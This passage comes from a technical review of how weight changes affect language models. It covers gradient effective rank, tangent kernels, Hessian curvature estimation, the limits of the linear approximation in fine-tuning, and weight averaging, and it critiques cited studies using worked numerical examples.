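Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found effective ranks between 2 and 8 in their synthetic transformer and between 3 and 8 in LoRA adapters on two small GPT-2 models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 500 million weights, the ranks ranged from single digits to the low teens. The relevant comparison for these ranks is with the number of minibatches, rather than with the much larger number of weights.

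The rank cannot exceed m, the number of gradients, even if the gradients are pure noise. In a space with millions of dimensions, 32 random vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular, so their Gram matrix K has 32 nearly equal eigenvalues. It takes 29 of them to reach 90% of the total. An effective rank of 29 from 32 gradients would therefore not be evidence of low-dimensional structure, even in a model with 500 million weights.

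Unequal gradient lengths can lower the effective rank much further. If 31 of the random gradients have length 1 and the last has length 20, the long one contributes 400 of the total squared length of 431, or 93%. The effective rank is then 1, although the directions are still random.

A large shared mean has a similar effect. Suppose each of 32 gradients is the sum of a common mean of length 3 and independent noise of length 1. The largest eigenvalue of GᵀG is then 32 × 9 + 1 = 289, out of a total of 320, so the effective rank is again 1. Subtracting the mean leaves 31 equal eigenvalues, and the effective rank rises to 28. The mean gradient is a useful direction for reducing the loss, but a large mean does not imply that the task's gradients vary in only a few directions.

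The result also depends on minibatch size. Making each minibatch nine times larger cuts the length of the gradient noise to a third. If the mean gradient and the noise start out equally long, this lowers the effective rank of 32 gradients from 26 to 1, with no change to the model or the task.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko address some of these problems with a control, in which they replace each gradient with a Gaussian vector of the same length and estimate the rank the same way. On Qwen-3B, using only the MLP weights, the measured rank was clearly below the control's. On Qwen-7B, the two ranks were essentially the same, so they could not distinguish the low rank from sampling noise.

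This control accounts for the number of minibatches and for unequal lengths, but not for a shared mean, because random vectors have no common direction. The Qwen-3B result shows that the gradients are more aligned than chance, but one shared direction could explain this. Repeating the comparison with the mean subtracted would help to test that explanation. The Qwen-7B result doesn't rule out a low-dimensional structure, because noise could hide one when there are only a few dozen minibatches. Using larger minibatches, or more of them, might reveal it.

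### Comparing two subspaces

The overlap between two r-dimensional subspaces is the average squared cosine of their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles.

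For example, the horizontal plane in three-dimensional space and a second plane tilted by 60 degrees share a line, so the cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0.5, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. This is slightly below 0.667, the average overlap of two random planes in three dimensions. In general, the average overlap of two random r-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space is r/D.

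For a rank of r = 8 and D = 500,000 weights, r/D is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko report a random baseline of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for their synthetic transformer. The mean overlap between the gradient subspaces of different tasks was 0.11, about 1,800 times that baseline.

However, this baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that gradients are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas tasks in the same network share an output layer and probably many internal features. At rank 8, a single shared direction gives an overlap of 0.125 even if the subspaces are otherwise perpendicular. An overlap of 0.11 may therefore reflect little more than one common direction, though the comparison is rough because Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko weight the directions in their score.

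Sketching raises the overlap expected by chance. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces overlap by about 0.002 on average in a 4,096-dimensional sketch, compared with 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ in the original 500-million-dimensional space. The baseline should therefore use the same sketch as the measurement.

A split-half check estimates the highest overlap that the method could find given sampling noise. One randomly divides the minibatches for one task at one checkpoint into two halves, estimates a subspace from each, and computes their overlap, which would be 1 without sampling noise. If it is only 0.4, then an overlap of 0.35 between two tasks or two checkpoints is close to the highest the method could have found. Without this check, noise in the estimates can be mistaken for a difference between tasks or a drift during training.

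### The tangent kernel on a sample of inputs

The same inner-product calculation gives the neural tangent kernel when the columns of G are the gradients of the network's output on different inputs, rather than the gradients of the loss on different minibatches. For a network with one output, the kernel on n inputs is an n × n matrix.

Computing the kernel can take much less time than fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it for LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, using 32 random training examples and about 36,800 adapter weights. The calculation took 33 seconds for a grammar dataset, compared with 187 seconds for fine-tuning, and about four minutes for a large set of Yelp reviews, compared with nearly 13 hours.

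They used the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, to predict how well fine-tuning would go. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so they added 0.0001 to both, which makes the ratio depend mostly on the largest. They report that the results were robust to the choice of examples, but the smallest eigenvalue had almost no effect on those results.

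The Jacobian J becomes very large when a network has many outputs. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that storing it for 1,000 inputs, 100 output classes and 100 million weights would take 40,000 GB. Lin avoids storing it by computing only the kernel's product with a vector v, J(Jᵀv). A backward pass gives Jᵀv, and a forward-mode pass multiplies the result by J. About 2*k* such products are enough to approximate the *k* leading eigenvectors.

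Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input, so it can be compared with a property of the inputs. Lin tested this on a small network trained to add numbers modulo 29, where earlier research had identified the features the network uses. The kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, and one known family of 28 features lay almost entirely within the span of the first group, with an overlap score of 27.5 out of 28. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the 1.9 expected by chance for 56 and 28 dimensions among the 841 possible inputs (56 × 28/841).

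However, the first group matched the features even before training. Lin attributes this to the form of the inputs and the network's architecture, so in this case the match is not evidence of learning. The second group's match with another family of features grew during training, most quickly around when accuracy on new examples began to rise. This method therefore requires an untrained network as a control.

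Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights, using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. The kernel covered one MLP matrix at a time. For each of 14 grammatical properties, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best of the leading 25 eigenvectors from each layer and the other half to score it. The score was the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so chance is 0.5.

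Kernel eigenvectors scored higher than the principal components of the activations (the directions in which the activations vary most) on 13 of the 14 properties. For plural forms, the scores were 0.80 and 0.72, but many of the other gaps were under 0.04. The evidence is correlational because Lin did not test whether changing the model along these directions changed its behaviour.

### Curvature

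The Hessian H can also be studied through its product with a vector v. This product, Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. One exact method computes it by differentiating g·v with respect to the weights, where g is the gradient and v is held fixed. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that this takes two backpropagation passes. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million weights, one product over 128 images took about five seconds on an ordinary processor. *Scalable Meta-Learning* favours applying forward-mode differentiation to the gradient calculation, which avoids storing the activations from the inner backward pass.

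Exact products are difficult when a model is spread over many processors, because common training software cannot differentiate twice through the communication between them. *HessFormer* (2025) introduced software that can, and applied it to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev instead estimate the product from the difference between the gradients at θ + εv and θ − εv, which takes two ordinary gradient passes. On a model with 32 billion weights, one product took them 22 seconds on eight processors, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer, which used a smaller batch.

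A single product describes the curvature along one direction. Lanczos iteration combines several products to estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues:

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁·Hq₁.
3. Subtract from Hq₁ its component along q₁, record the length β₁ of what remains, and divide by that length to get q₂.
4. Repeat with each new vector, subtracting the components along earlier ones.
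5. Put the α values on the diagonal of a small matrix and the β values next to the diagonal, and compute its eigenvalues.

Suppose H has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and q₁ lies midway between their eigenvectors. Then α₁ = 5.5 and β₁ = 4.5, and the next vector gives α₂ = 5.5. The small matrix has 5.5 on the diagonal and 4.5 off it, and its eigenvalues are exactly 10 and 1. For a large model, the number of steps is far below the number of weights. The estimates of the extreme eigenvalues then converge first, and the method can't separate the closely spaced ones in the middle. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses both the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the small matrix to estimate what share of H's eigenvalues lies in each range.

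Rounding errors make the q vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, which produces false copies of eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) prevents this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier ones. This requires keeping every vector in memory, and 100 vectors for a 500-million-weight model take 200 GB. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in bfloat16, which halves the memory, barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M. Using 30 times as much data also made little difference.

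For OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, the researchers ran only ten steps and left out the correction for drifting vectors. They found large negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downward in some directions. But ten steps give only ten points on the spectrum, and the researchers call the result indicative because they do not know the model's training data.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates the whole matrix in a compact form. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega et al., 2026) uses it to stop one task vector from disturbing the model's behaviour on other tasks. To first order, a task vector τ changes the output on an input by Jτ. The mean squared size of this change over a set of inputs is τᵀMτ, where M is the average of JᵀJ over those inputs. M is the Gauss-Newton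 matrix for a squared loss, which is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were linear in its weights.

K-FAC approximates M one layer at a time. For one input and one output coordinate, let h be the activation entering the layer and u the derivative of that output with respect to the layer's result. A change ΔW to the layer's matrix alters the output by uᵀΔW h. The mean square of this change depends on the average product of uuᵀ and hhᵀ, which K-FAC approximates by averaging each separately and multiplying the averages. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, storing the two averages takes 4.7 megabytes instead of 1.4 terabytes. Porrello and colleagues can then share these averages between tasks instead of sharing the training data. Computing the average of uuᵀ exactly takes one backward pass per output class for each example, while a random estimate usually takes one per example.

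The product of two averages can differ greatly from the average of the products. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and that (h², u²) is (1, 9) on one example and (9, 1) on another. The true average product is 9, but K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25. K-FAC needs a further approximation in transformers because each matrix acts at many token positions. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) uses K-FAC to choose starting directions for LoRA that bring its predictions closer to those of full fine-tuning. One version of the method drops the interactions between tokens, and another pools over tokens.

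Treating each layer separately also ignores the curvature between layers. To measure the effect of this omission, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and compared each layer's part of the result with the result of using only that layer's part of the vector. On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the mean relative error was 0.94 and the mean cosine similarity was 0.31. The squared cosine is about 0.1, so a layer's own curvature accounted for roughly a tenth of the squared length of the result. If all 28 layers had equal influence, that share would be only about 4%, so the curvature within a layer may still be stronger than the curvature between any two layers.

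On a DeepSeek coding model that Granziol and Juarev had fine-tuned, the mean error was 1.21, which is worse than predicting zero, and the mean cosine was 0.004. This second result may partly be noise, because they fine-tuned the model in mixed precision and the differences had a mean length of about 0.004, below the error of about 0.01 that they expect from bfloat16 arithmetic. Both experiments used the full Hessian, whereas K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, so they are only indirect evidence about K-FAC's error.

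### Sampling the neighbourhood of a checkpoint

Another approach samples many weight settings around the checkpoint and measures how quantities vary together across them, whereas derivatives describe a single point in weight space. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes gradient steps with added Gaussian noise. *Structural Inference* (2025) adds a pull towards the trained weights so that the samples stay nearby. Settings with lower loss appear more often in the samples, to a degree set by a parameter β.

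A susceptibility is one quantity estimated in this way. *Patterning* (2026) defines it as the derivative of an average over the samples with respect to a change in the data distribution. If new data change the loss from L to L + sΔL, where s is small, the average of a quantity φ changes with s at a rate of −β times the covariance between φ and ΔL. Samples drawn with the original data are enough to estimate this covariance, so no retraining is needed.

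*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies this to individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. It takes 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 kinds of text, and computes the covariance between the loss on each token and a quantity measured for each head. Each token then has a list of covariances, one per head.

These covariances are closely related to the tangent kernel. If φ and the loss are both nearly linear over the sampled region, with gradients a and b, their covariance is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. If the samples spread equally in all directions, this is a constant times the inner product of the two gradients. In practice, the sampler moves less along steeply curved directions, so those directions contribute less to the covariance.

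The local learning coefficient is also estimated from this kind of sampling. It is β times the amount by which the samples' mean loss exceeds the loss at the checkpoint. If the loss is quadratic and the pull towards the checkpoint is weak, each direction in which the loss curves upward adds one half to the coefficient, however steep the curve, and flat directions add nothing. The coefficient therefore measures how many directions affect the loss, but not how strongly each one does, which can be read from the Hessian's eigenvalues.

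Both estimates depend on the sampler's step size, the strength of the pull and β, which determine how far the samples spread. They also require long runs, because consecutive samples are similar and a covariance estimated from few independent samples is noisy. Repeating the calculation with several settings shows whether a result holds across neighbourhoods of different sizes.

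## How large a weight change can be before the linear approximation fails

Taylor's theorem guarantees that a small enough weight change has a nearly linear effect wherever the network is smooth, but it doesn't specify how small the change must be. For a given model, the limit depends on the direction of the change, the accuracy required, and whether one wants to predict the loss, the output scores or a hidden activation.

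### Separating slope from curvature

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measure the limit for the loss by stepping the same distance forwards and backwards. They draw a vector δ with independent standard Gaussian entries, one per weight, and multiply it by a scale σ, so that σ is the typical change to each weight. They then compute two quantities:

F₁ = ½ [L(θ + σδ) − L(θ − σδ)]

F₂ = ½ [L(θ + σδ) + L(θ − σδ) − 2L(θ)]

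F₁ and F₂ add up to the full change in loss for the forward step. F₁ isolates the slope, so it is zero at the bottom of a symmetric bowl, where the loss rises equally in both directions. F₂ isolates the curvature. If the loss were linear, it would rise in one direction by as much as it fell in the other, and F₂ would be zero.

F₁ and F₂ separate linear from second-order effects accurately only for small steps, because F₁ contains every odd term of the Taylor series and F₂ every even term. A third-derivative effect, for example, counts as part of the slope. For the network y = tanh(wx) at w = 0.5 and x = 1, with the loss (1 − y)², a step of 0.1 in w gives F₁ = −0.085 and F₂ = 0.010, so F₁ is more than eight times as large as F₂ in magnitude. A step of 1 gives F₁ = −1.06 and F₂ = 0.78. The true linear term for this step is −0.85, so higher odd terms have inflated F₁ by about a quarter. Doubling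 σ can expose this error, because a true linear part doubles and a true second-order part quadruples.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the linear part of a random weight change's effect dominates around σ = 10⁻⁴. At larger scales, curvature dominated and random changes damaged the model. At much smaller scales, the effect of a change is too small to distinguish from noise.

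The range also depended on the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, both had a band of scales with many linear and convex directions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most directions were concave (F₂ was negative) at every scale. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko conclude that no fixed direction is preferred here and that random search turns into noise.

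The sign of F₂ alone doesn't support that conclusion. If F₂ is negative, the losses after the two steps average less than the original loss, so at least one step lowered it. If most directions are concave, the measured loss should therefore be easy to reduce. The reductions may be too small to change any answers, or they may hold only for the examples used in the sweep, but the sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

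### Why random directions lose linearity early

A short calculation shows what sets the upper edge of the range. Let a be the negative gradient of the loss, the direction of steepest improvement, and let H be the Hessian. To second order,

F₁ ≈ −σ a·δ and F₂ ≈ ½σ² δᵀHδ

For Gaussian δ, the product a·δ has mean zero and standard deviation ‖a‖, so the linear part has a typical size of σ‖a‖. The number of weights, D, does not appear in this expression because δ has a length of about √D but is nearly perpendicular to a, with a typical cosine of 1/√D, and the two factors cancel.

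The curvature part behaves differently. The entries of δ are independent with variance 1, so the average of δᵀHδ is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, its trace. The average curvature part is σ² tr(H)/2, to which every curved direction in weight space contributes. If the trace is positive, the two parts have equal size when σ‖a‖ = σ² tr(H)/2, or

σ = 2‖a‖ / tr(H)

At this crossover, the error of the linear approximation is as large as the typical linear effect. To keep the average curvature part below 10% of the typical linear part, σ must be ten times smaller. The formula also implies that the range over which the approximation holds shrinks during training on the same loss, because ‖a‖ approaches zero near a minimum while the trace generally does not.

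Suppose a model has a million weights and a gradient of length 1, and ten eigenvalues of its Hessian equal 100 while the rest equal 0.01. The ten large eigenvalues add up to 1,000 and the small ones to about 10,000, so the trace is about 11,000 and most of it comes from directions that are almost flat. The crossover is at σ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

In this example, the linear part can raise or lower the loss, but the curvature part raises it by nearly the same amount for every draw. The curvature part's standard deviation is σ²‖H‖/√2, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of H, which is only about 4% of its mean. About 46% of random changes lower the loss at a tenth of the crossover scale, 16% at the crossover, and only about one in 740 at three times the crossover. This would explain why Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko saw every direction degrade the loss at large scales.

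A step along the gradient mostly avoids this problem. For a step of length s along a, the linear part is s‖a‖ and the curvature part is s²κ/2, where κ is the curvature in that direction. The two parts are equal at s = 2‖a‖/κ, which is 0.2 in the example if κ is 10. The random change is almost as long when its own two parts are equal, with a length of σ√D, or about 0.18. But its linear part is typically 0.00018, about 1,100 times smaller than the gradient step's linear part of 0.2.

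The ratio of these two effects is tr(H)/κ, which is at least 1 whenever H has no negative eigenvalues. In that case, a gradient step can change the loss at least as much as a typical random step before the curvature term matches the linear term. The gradient step is not necessarily longer, because gradients often point along directions of high curvature. If κ were 100 in the example, the gradient step would reach its crossover at a length of only 0.02.

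For the same reason, σ and a learning rate are not interchangeable. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko treat a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ as the value their sweep had marked as linear. A random change with σ = 10⁻⁴ has a length of about 2.2 in a model with 500 million weights. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ is 10⁻⁴ times as long as the gradient and points in a direction with a different curvature, so its linear range has to be measured separately.

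### How activations can stay linear while the loss curves

Even if every activation and output of a network were exactly linear in the weights, the loss could still be curved, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the outputs. Let z be the vector of outputs for one input and J its Jacobian with respect to the weights. The Hessian of the loss is then

H = Jᵀ B J + Σₖ cₖ Hₖ

where B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, cₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the k-th output, and Hₖ is that output's own Hessian. Only the second term measures a failure of linearity in the network. The first term remains even when every Hₖ is zero.

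In the tanh network, the output can be nearly linear in the weight even when the loss is not. Suppose the target equals the current output, 0.462, and the loss is the squared difference. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so the linear rule predicts no change in the loss. If w rises by 0.1, the linear rule is only about 5% off for the change in output, but it misses the entire 0.0056 rise in the loss.

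Averaging over examples widens the difference in linearity between the outputs and the loss. When a weight change lowers the loss on one example and raises it on another, the two slopes partly cancel in the mean loss. The curvature term JᵀBJ cannot cancel, because for squared and cross-entropy losses it is never negative in any direction. If two examples have slopes of 1 and −1 and each has a curvature of 1, the mean loss has a slope of 0 and a curvature of 1. The mean loss over a training set can therefore be strongly curved around a checkpoint where the output on each example responds almost linearly to weight changes.

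The immediate effect of some weight changes is exactly linear. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) considers a matrix that writes into the residual stream. Changing this matrix by any Δ shifts the stream by exactly Δm, where m is the activation that the matrix receives. If the matrix is the output matrix of the last MLP, the shift passes only through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, before the model computes its output scores. An earlier shift, even one from the attention part of the last layer, also passes through at least one MLP, which can add curvature.

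### A test of the outputs of a seven-billion-weight model

Dufour and colleagues tested whether a language model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities, change linearly with its weights. They used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They wanted to know whether random weight changes improve a model by uncovering hidden experts or simply by varying its outputs, but their measurement also provides direct evidence about the size of the linear regime.

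They used a fixed set of texts, each a puzzle followed by the unmodified model's answer. For each of 32 random weight changes, they ran the changed model over these texts and recorded every position where its top-scoring token differed from the original model's. They also used forward-mode differentiation to compute the exact first-order change in the logits, and added it to the original logits. The table shows how often the top-scoring token under these linearised logits matched the changed model's at the recorded positions. The last column is 100% minus this agreement.

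| Scale σ | Agreement, with 95% confidence interval | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 97.5 ± 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 94.7 ± 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 89.7 ± 2.1% | 10.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 75.9 ± 2.6% | 24.1% |
| 4 × 10⁻³ | 47.2 ± 2.1% | 52.8% |
| 6 × 10⁻³ | 25.3 ± 1.4% | 74.7% |

The disagreement roughly doubles each time σ doubles, as it should for a first-order approximation, whose relative error grows in proportion to the change. Accuracy falls gradually, with no sharp boundary. At σ = 10⁻³, the scale Dufour and colleagues used in their main experiments with full-weight changes, the approximation misses about one switch in ten.

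These percentages measure how well the linear rule reproduces token switches, not how accurately it predicts the logit shifts. Suppose that two tokens compete at each position, and that the gaps between their original scores are spread evenly over the relevant range. If a weight change moves the scores by 1.0 relative to each other and the linear rule predicts 0.9, the rule misses only the switches at positions where the gap is between 0.9 and 1.0, which are a tenth of the total. If the rule predicts 1.1, it reproduces every real switch but adds some false ones, which the score ignores. The disagreement is then roughly the average relative shortfall, with overestimates counted as zero. Counting false switches would have made the test stricter.

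The fixed texts also make the test easier than ordinary use. When a model writes freely, one different token changes the context for every later token, so a small error in the logits can lead to a different answer. Dufour and colleagues state that their results don't establish equivalence for whole sequences.

The two studies' estimates of the linear regime are not directly comparable because they measure different quantities. In the first study, curvature dominates above about σ = 10⁻⁴, but this is curvature in the mean loss, which can curve while the logits remain nearly linear. The second study measures the top-scoring token, and the linear approximation still reproduces nine out of ten switches at σ = 10⁻³. The thresholds also differ, since the first study's F₁ and F₂ compare two parts of the same change, while the second study's agreement score compares a prediction with the outcome.

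The models and tasks also differ. The same σ produces a weight change about 3.7 times as long in a model with seven billion weights as in one with 500 million, and its effect depends on how large the original weights are, so neither study's range transfers to the other model. Running both measurements on one model, with the same random changes and the same texts, would show how much of the tenfold difference comes from the loss function.

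### Whether whole fine-tuning runs stay linear

A fine-tuning run takes many gradient steps, and the gradient can change direction along the way, so the linear range of a single step doesn't determine whether the whole run stays linear. Theorists usually compare two training runs instead, one of the real network and one of its linearised version, which keeps the Jacobian of the original checkpoint throughout.

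Malladi and colleagues (2023) brought this comparison to language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and proved that fine-tuning can follow the tangent kernel under certain conditions, such as phrasing the task as a meaningful prompt. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that the paper's experiments show linear behaviour in only some cases. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also had a mixed result, for CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning left the linear regime, and they trained the linearised model directly to keep the benefits of linearity.

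Rahimi Afzal and colleagues instead keep the real network close to its linearisation by adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ₀ is the pre-trained checkpoint. For a squared loss and infinitesimally small gradient steps, they prove that the distance moved after training time t is at most

2KE (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Here E is the length of the vector of initial errors on the training examples, and K is the fastest rate at which the outputs change with the weights near θ₀. The distance can never exceed 2KE/λ with the penalty, whereas the bound without it is 2KEt, which grows with the training time t.

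They also bound the gap between the outputs of the two trained models:

2K²E (4ME/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

where M is the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes with the weights. Both K and M need only apply within some radius r of θ₀. The training run is certain to stay within that radius if λ is at least 2KE/r.

This bound gives limited support for the penalty, because it keeps growing with t even for large λ and does not always fall as λ rises. With K, M and E set to 1, the bound at t = 2 is 16 in the limit of no penalty and 4 in the limit of a very strong one. At t = 0.1, the same limits are 0.04 and 0.2, so the bound is tighter without the penalty. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of increasing λ diminishes because of the "+ 1" in the formula.

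The experiments train rank-8 LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base. Unlike the theory, they use a cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately. They also switch off the penalty wherever it would work against reducing the loss, whereas the penalty in the bound is constant. The table gives results for the grammar dataset CoLA and the film-review dataset SST-2. The gap is the length of the difference between the two models' outputs.

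| λ | CoLA, distance moved | CoLA, gap | SST-2, distance moved | SST-2, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 3.40 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 2.52 | 2.79 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap on both datasets but lowered accuracy, from 79.7% without a penalty to 74.6% on CoLA and from 91.6% to 89.3% on SST-2. Penalties of 10 or less made little difference to accuracy. The gap did not simply grow with the distance the weights moved. On SST-2, going from the smallest penalty to none let the weights move much further, but the gap shrank from 3.40 to 2.79.

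On CoLA, the strongest penalty cut the distance by 71% but the gap by only 28%. If the gap came only from second-order error along a fixed direction, it should have fallen by about 91%. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the two models train separately and end with different weights, so the gap includes both differences in training and the error of the linear approximation. Evaluating the linearised network at the real network's final weights would isolate that error. One would also need to know the total change in the outputs, because a gap of 1.06 could be a small fraction of that change or most of it.

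A second line of theory relies on width instead of a penalty. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that the error in a fine-tuned transformer's linearisation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, apart from logarithmic factors. Making every layer four times as wide would therefore roughly halve the bound. Their proof does not need Malladi and colleagues' assumption that the pre-trained network's gradient on the new task vanishes as the width grows, which amounts to assuming that pre-training has nearly solved the task already.

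They need other strong assumptions instead. Their model is trained for regression, has no positional encoding, and divides attention scores by the width of each attention head, where an ordinary transformer divides by the square root of that width. The learning rate must shrink as the network widens. The proof also depends on showing that pre-training leaves the weights close to their random starting values, within a distance that shrinks as the width grows. The pre-trained checkpoint then inherits the smoothness of the nearby random network. A real language model acquires most of its abilities during pre-training, so its weights probably do not stay this close to their starting values.

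Sun and Raskutti's experiments on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, test a consequence of the theory but do not measure the linearisation error. If fine-tuning follows the kernel, a task whose kernel eigenvalues decay faster should need fewer training examples. From 100 examples per task, they estimated the decay rate, β, as 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for a paraphrase dataset and 0.51 for RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The model learned the three tasks in that order, and the learning order also matched the order of β for three regression tasks.

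This is modest support, because three tasks fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and the estimates for two of the regression tasks, 0.60 and 0.58, lie within the reported uncertainty of each other. The predicted effect is also small. The theory predicts that the error falls with the number of examples N as N^(−2β/(2β + 1)), and this exponent is −0.55 for the Amazon reviews and −0.50 for RTE. With 500 examples, that difference changes the error by a factor of only about 1.35. Sentiment is also an easier task than inference for such a model, which could explain the same ordering without linearity.

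### Sensitivity to small perturbations

If fine-tuning were linear, two runs that used the same examples in the same order would also never move further apart in their weights than they were at the start, provided the learning rate was small enough. One can check this without computing a Jacobian. It follows because the squared and cross-entropy losses are convex in the weights when the network is linear in them, and a small enough gradient step on a convex loss never moves two sets of weights further apart.

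A real network's loss can curve downwards, so small differences between two training runs can grow. Along a direction of negative curvature, each step multiplies the difference by slightly more than 1. If the factor is 1.01, a difference of one millionth grows to about 0.02 after 1,000 steps. Granziol and Juarev found large negative eigenvalues in a 120-billion-weight model, which suggests that such growth is possible in large language models, although they measured curvature at a single checkpoint.

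If two fine-tuning runs start almost identically and end far apart, they cannot both have followed the same linearised network with a suitably small learning rate. However, two runs can stay close together even though both have left the linear regime. Even when runs diverge, a linear approximation recomputed at every checkpoint can be accurate for each step along the path, while the approximation from the starting point is useless by the end.

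### Averaging the weights of two models

A different kind of linearity concerns the path between two finished models. Let θ_A and θ_B be their weights, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. Layerwise linear feature connectivity is the property that, at every layer,

h(x; αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ α h(x; θ_A) + (1 − α) h(x; θ_B)

possibly up to a change of overall scale. In words, the activations of the weight-averaged model lie close to the average of the two models' activations. Cross-task linearity extends this to two models that start from the same pre-trained checkpoint and learn different tasks.

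If two models and their average all lie within the linear regime around a shared checkpoint θ₀, averaging their weights also averages their activations, because each activation equals the original one plus J times the weight change. But averaging can also work where the tangent approximation fails. In the tanh network with x = 1, take two models trained from w = 0.5, one ending at w = 1.5 and the other at w = 1.3. Their outputs are 0.905 and 0.862, with an average of 0.883. The model halfway between them, at w = 1.4, outputs almost the same value, 0.885, while the tangent line at w = 0.5 predicts 1.170. Averaging works here because the two models are close to each other, although both are far from where they started.

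For an activation coordinate with Hessian H, the averaging rule's second-order error at the midpoint has magnitude |dᵀHd|/8, where d = θ_A − θ_B is the difference between the two models' weights. The tangent prediction for model A has a second-order error of magnitude |τᵀHτ|/2, where τ = θ_A − θ₀ is model A's weight change from θ₀. If the two models move equal distances from θ₀ in perpendicular directions and the curvature is the same in every direction, the averaging error is half the tangent error.

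Cosine similarity, the usual measure, can also make the averaging rule look more accurate than it is. Suppose the original activation has length 10 and fine-tuning adds a perpendicular shift of length 1. The cosine between the old and new activations is 0.995. The averaged model's activations could therefore have a cosine near 1 with the average of the individual models' activations even if the averaged model had lost the shift entirely. Subtracting the original activation from both before comparing them avoids this problem, because only the changes from fine-tuning remain.

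Two experiments on language models come close to testing the rule, but they don't compare activations. Sun and Raskutti added the task vectors of two fine-tuned GPT-Neo-1.3B models to the original weights. Their theory predicts that each vector does not change the other task's outputs if the kernel functions for the two tasks are orthogonal. The combined model performed well on both tasks when the vectors were nearly orthogonal, and often when they were not. However, accuracy can stay high even when the outputs depart considerably from additivity, because the right answer only has to keep the highest score.

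Dufour and colleagues combined pairs of random weight changes to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that had scored well on Countdown. The combined models solved 69.8% of 200 new puzzles, compared with 69.7% for models with one change each. For pairs of unselected random changes, the corresponding figures were 69.3% and 69.4%. But they rescaled each combined change to the length of the individual changes. The average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 0.71 times as long as either one, so the models they tested were not true weight averages. To test cross-task linearity on a current language model, one would use the true weight average, subtract the unmodified model's activations, and measure the error at each layer relative to the size of the remaining shift.

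## Experiments that turn a known weight change into an activation shift

The most direct way to test the central relation is to take a known weight change, compute the activation shift it causes, and check whether adding that shift to the unmodified model's activations has the same effect as the weight change. Only a few experiments do this, all from 2026. Related work either trains the activation change directly or converts a steering vector into a weight edit.

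### Shifts in a synthetic transformer

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained a four-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream for 20,000 steps on four tasks with strings of digits: copying, reversing, sorting and modular addition. They then trained it on copying alone for 10,000 steps, which largely destroyed its ability to sort. After 100 more steps on the original mixture of tasks, it recovered enough to sort about 30% of the strings exactly right. The weight change over those 100 steps is known and has a useful effect.

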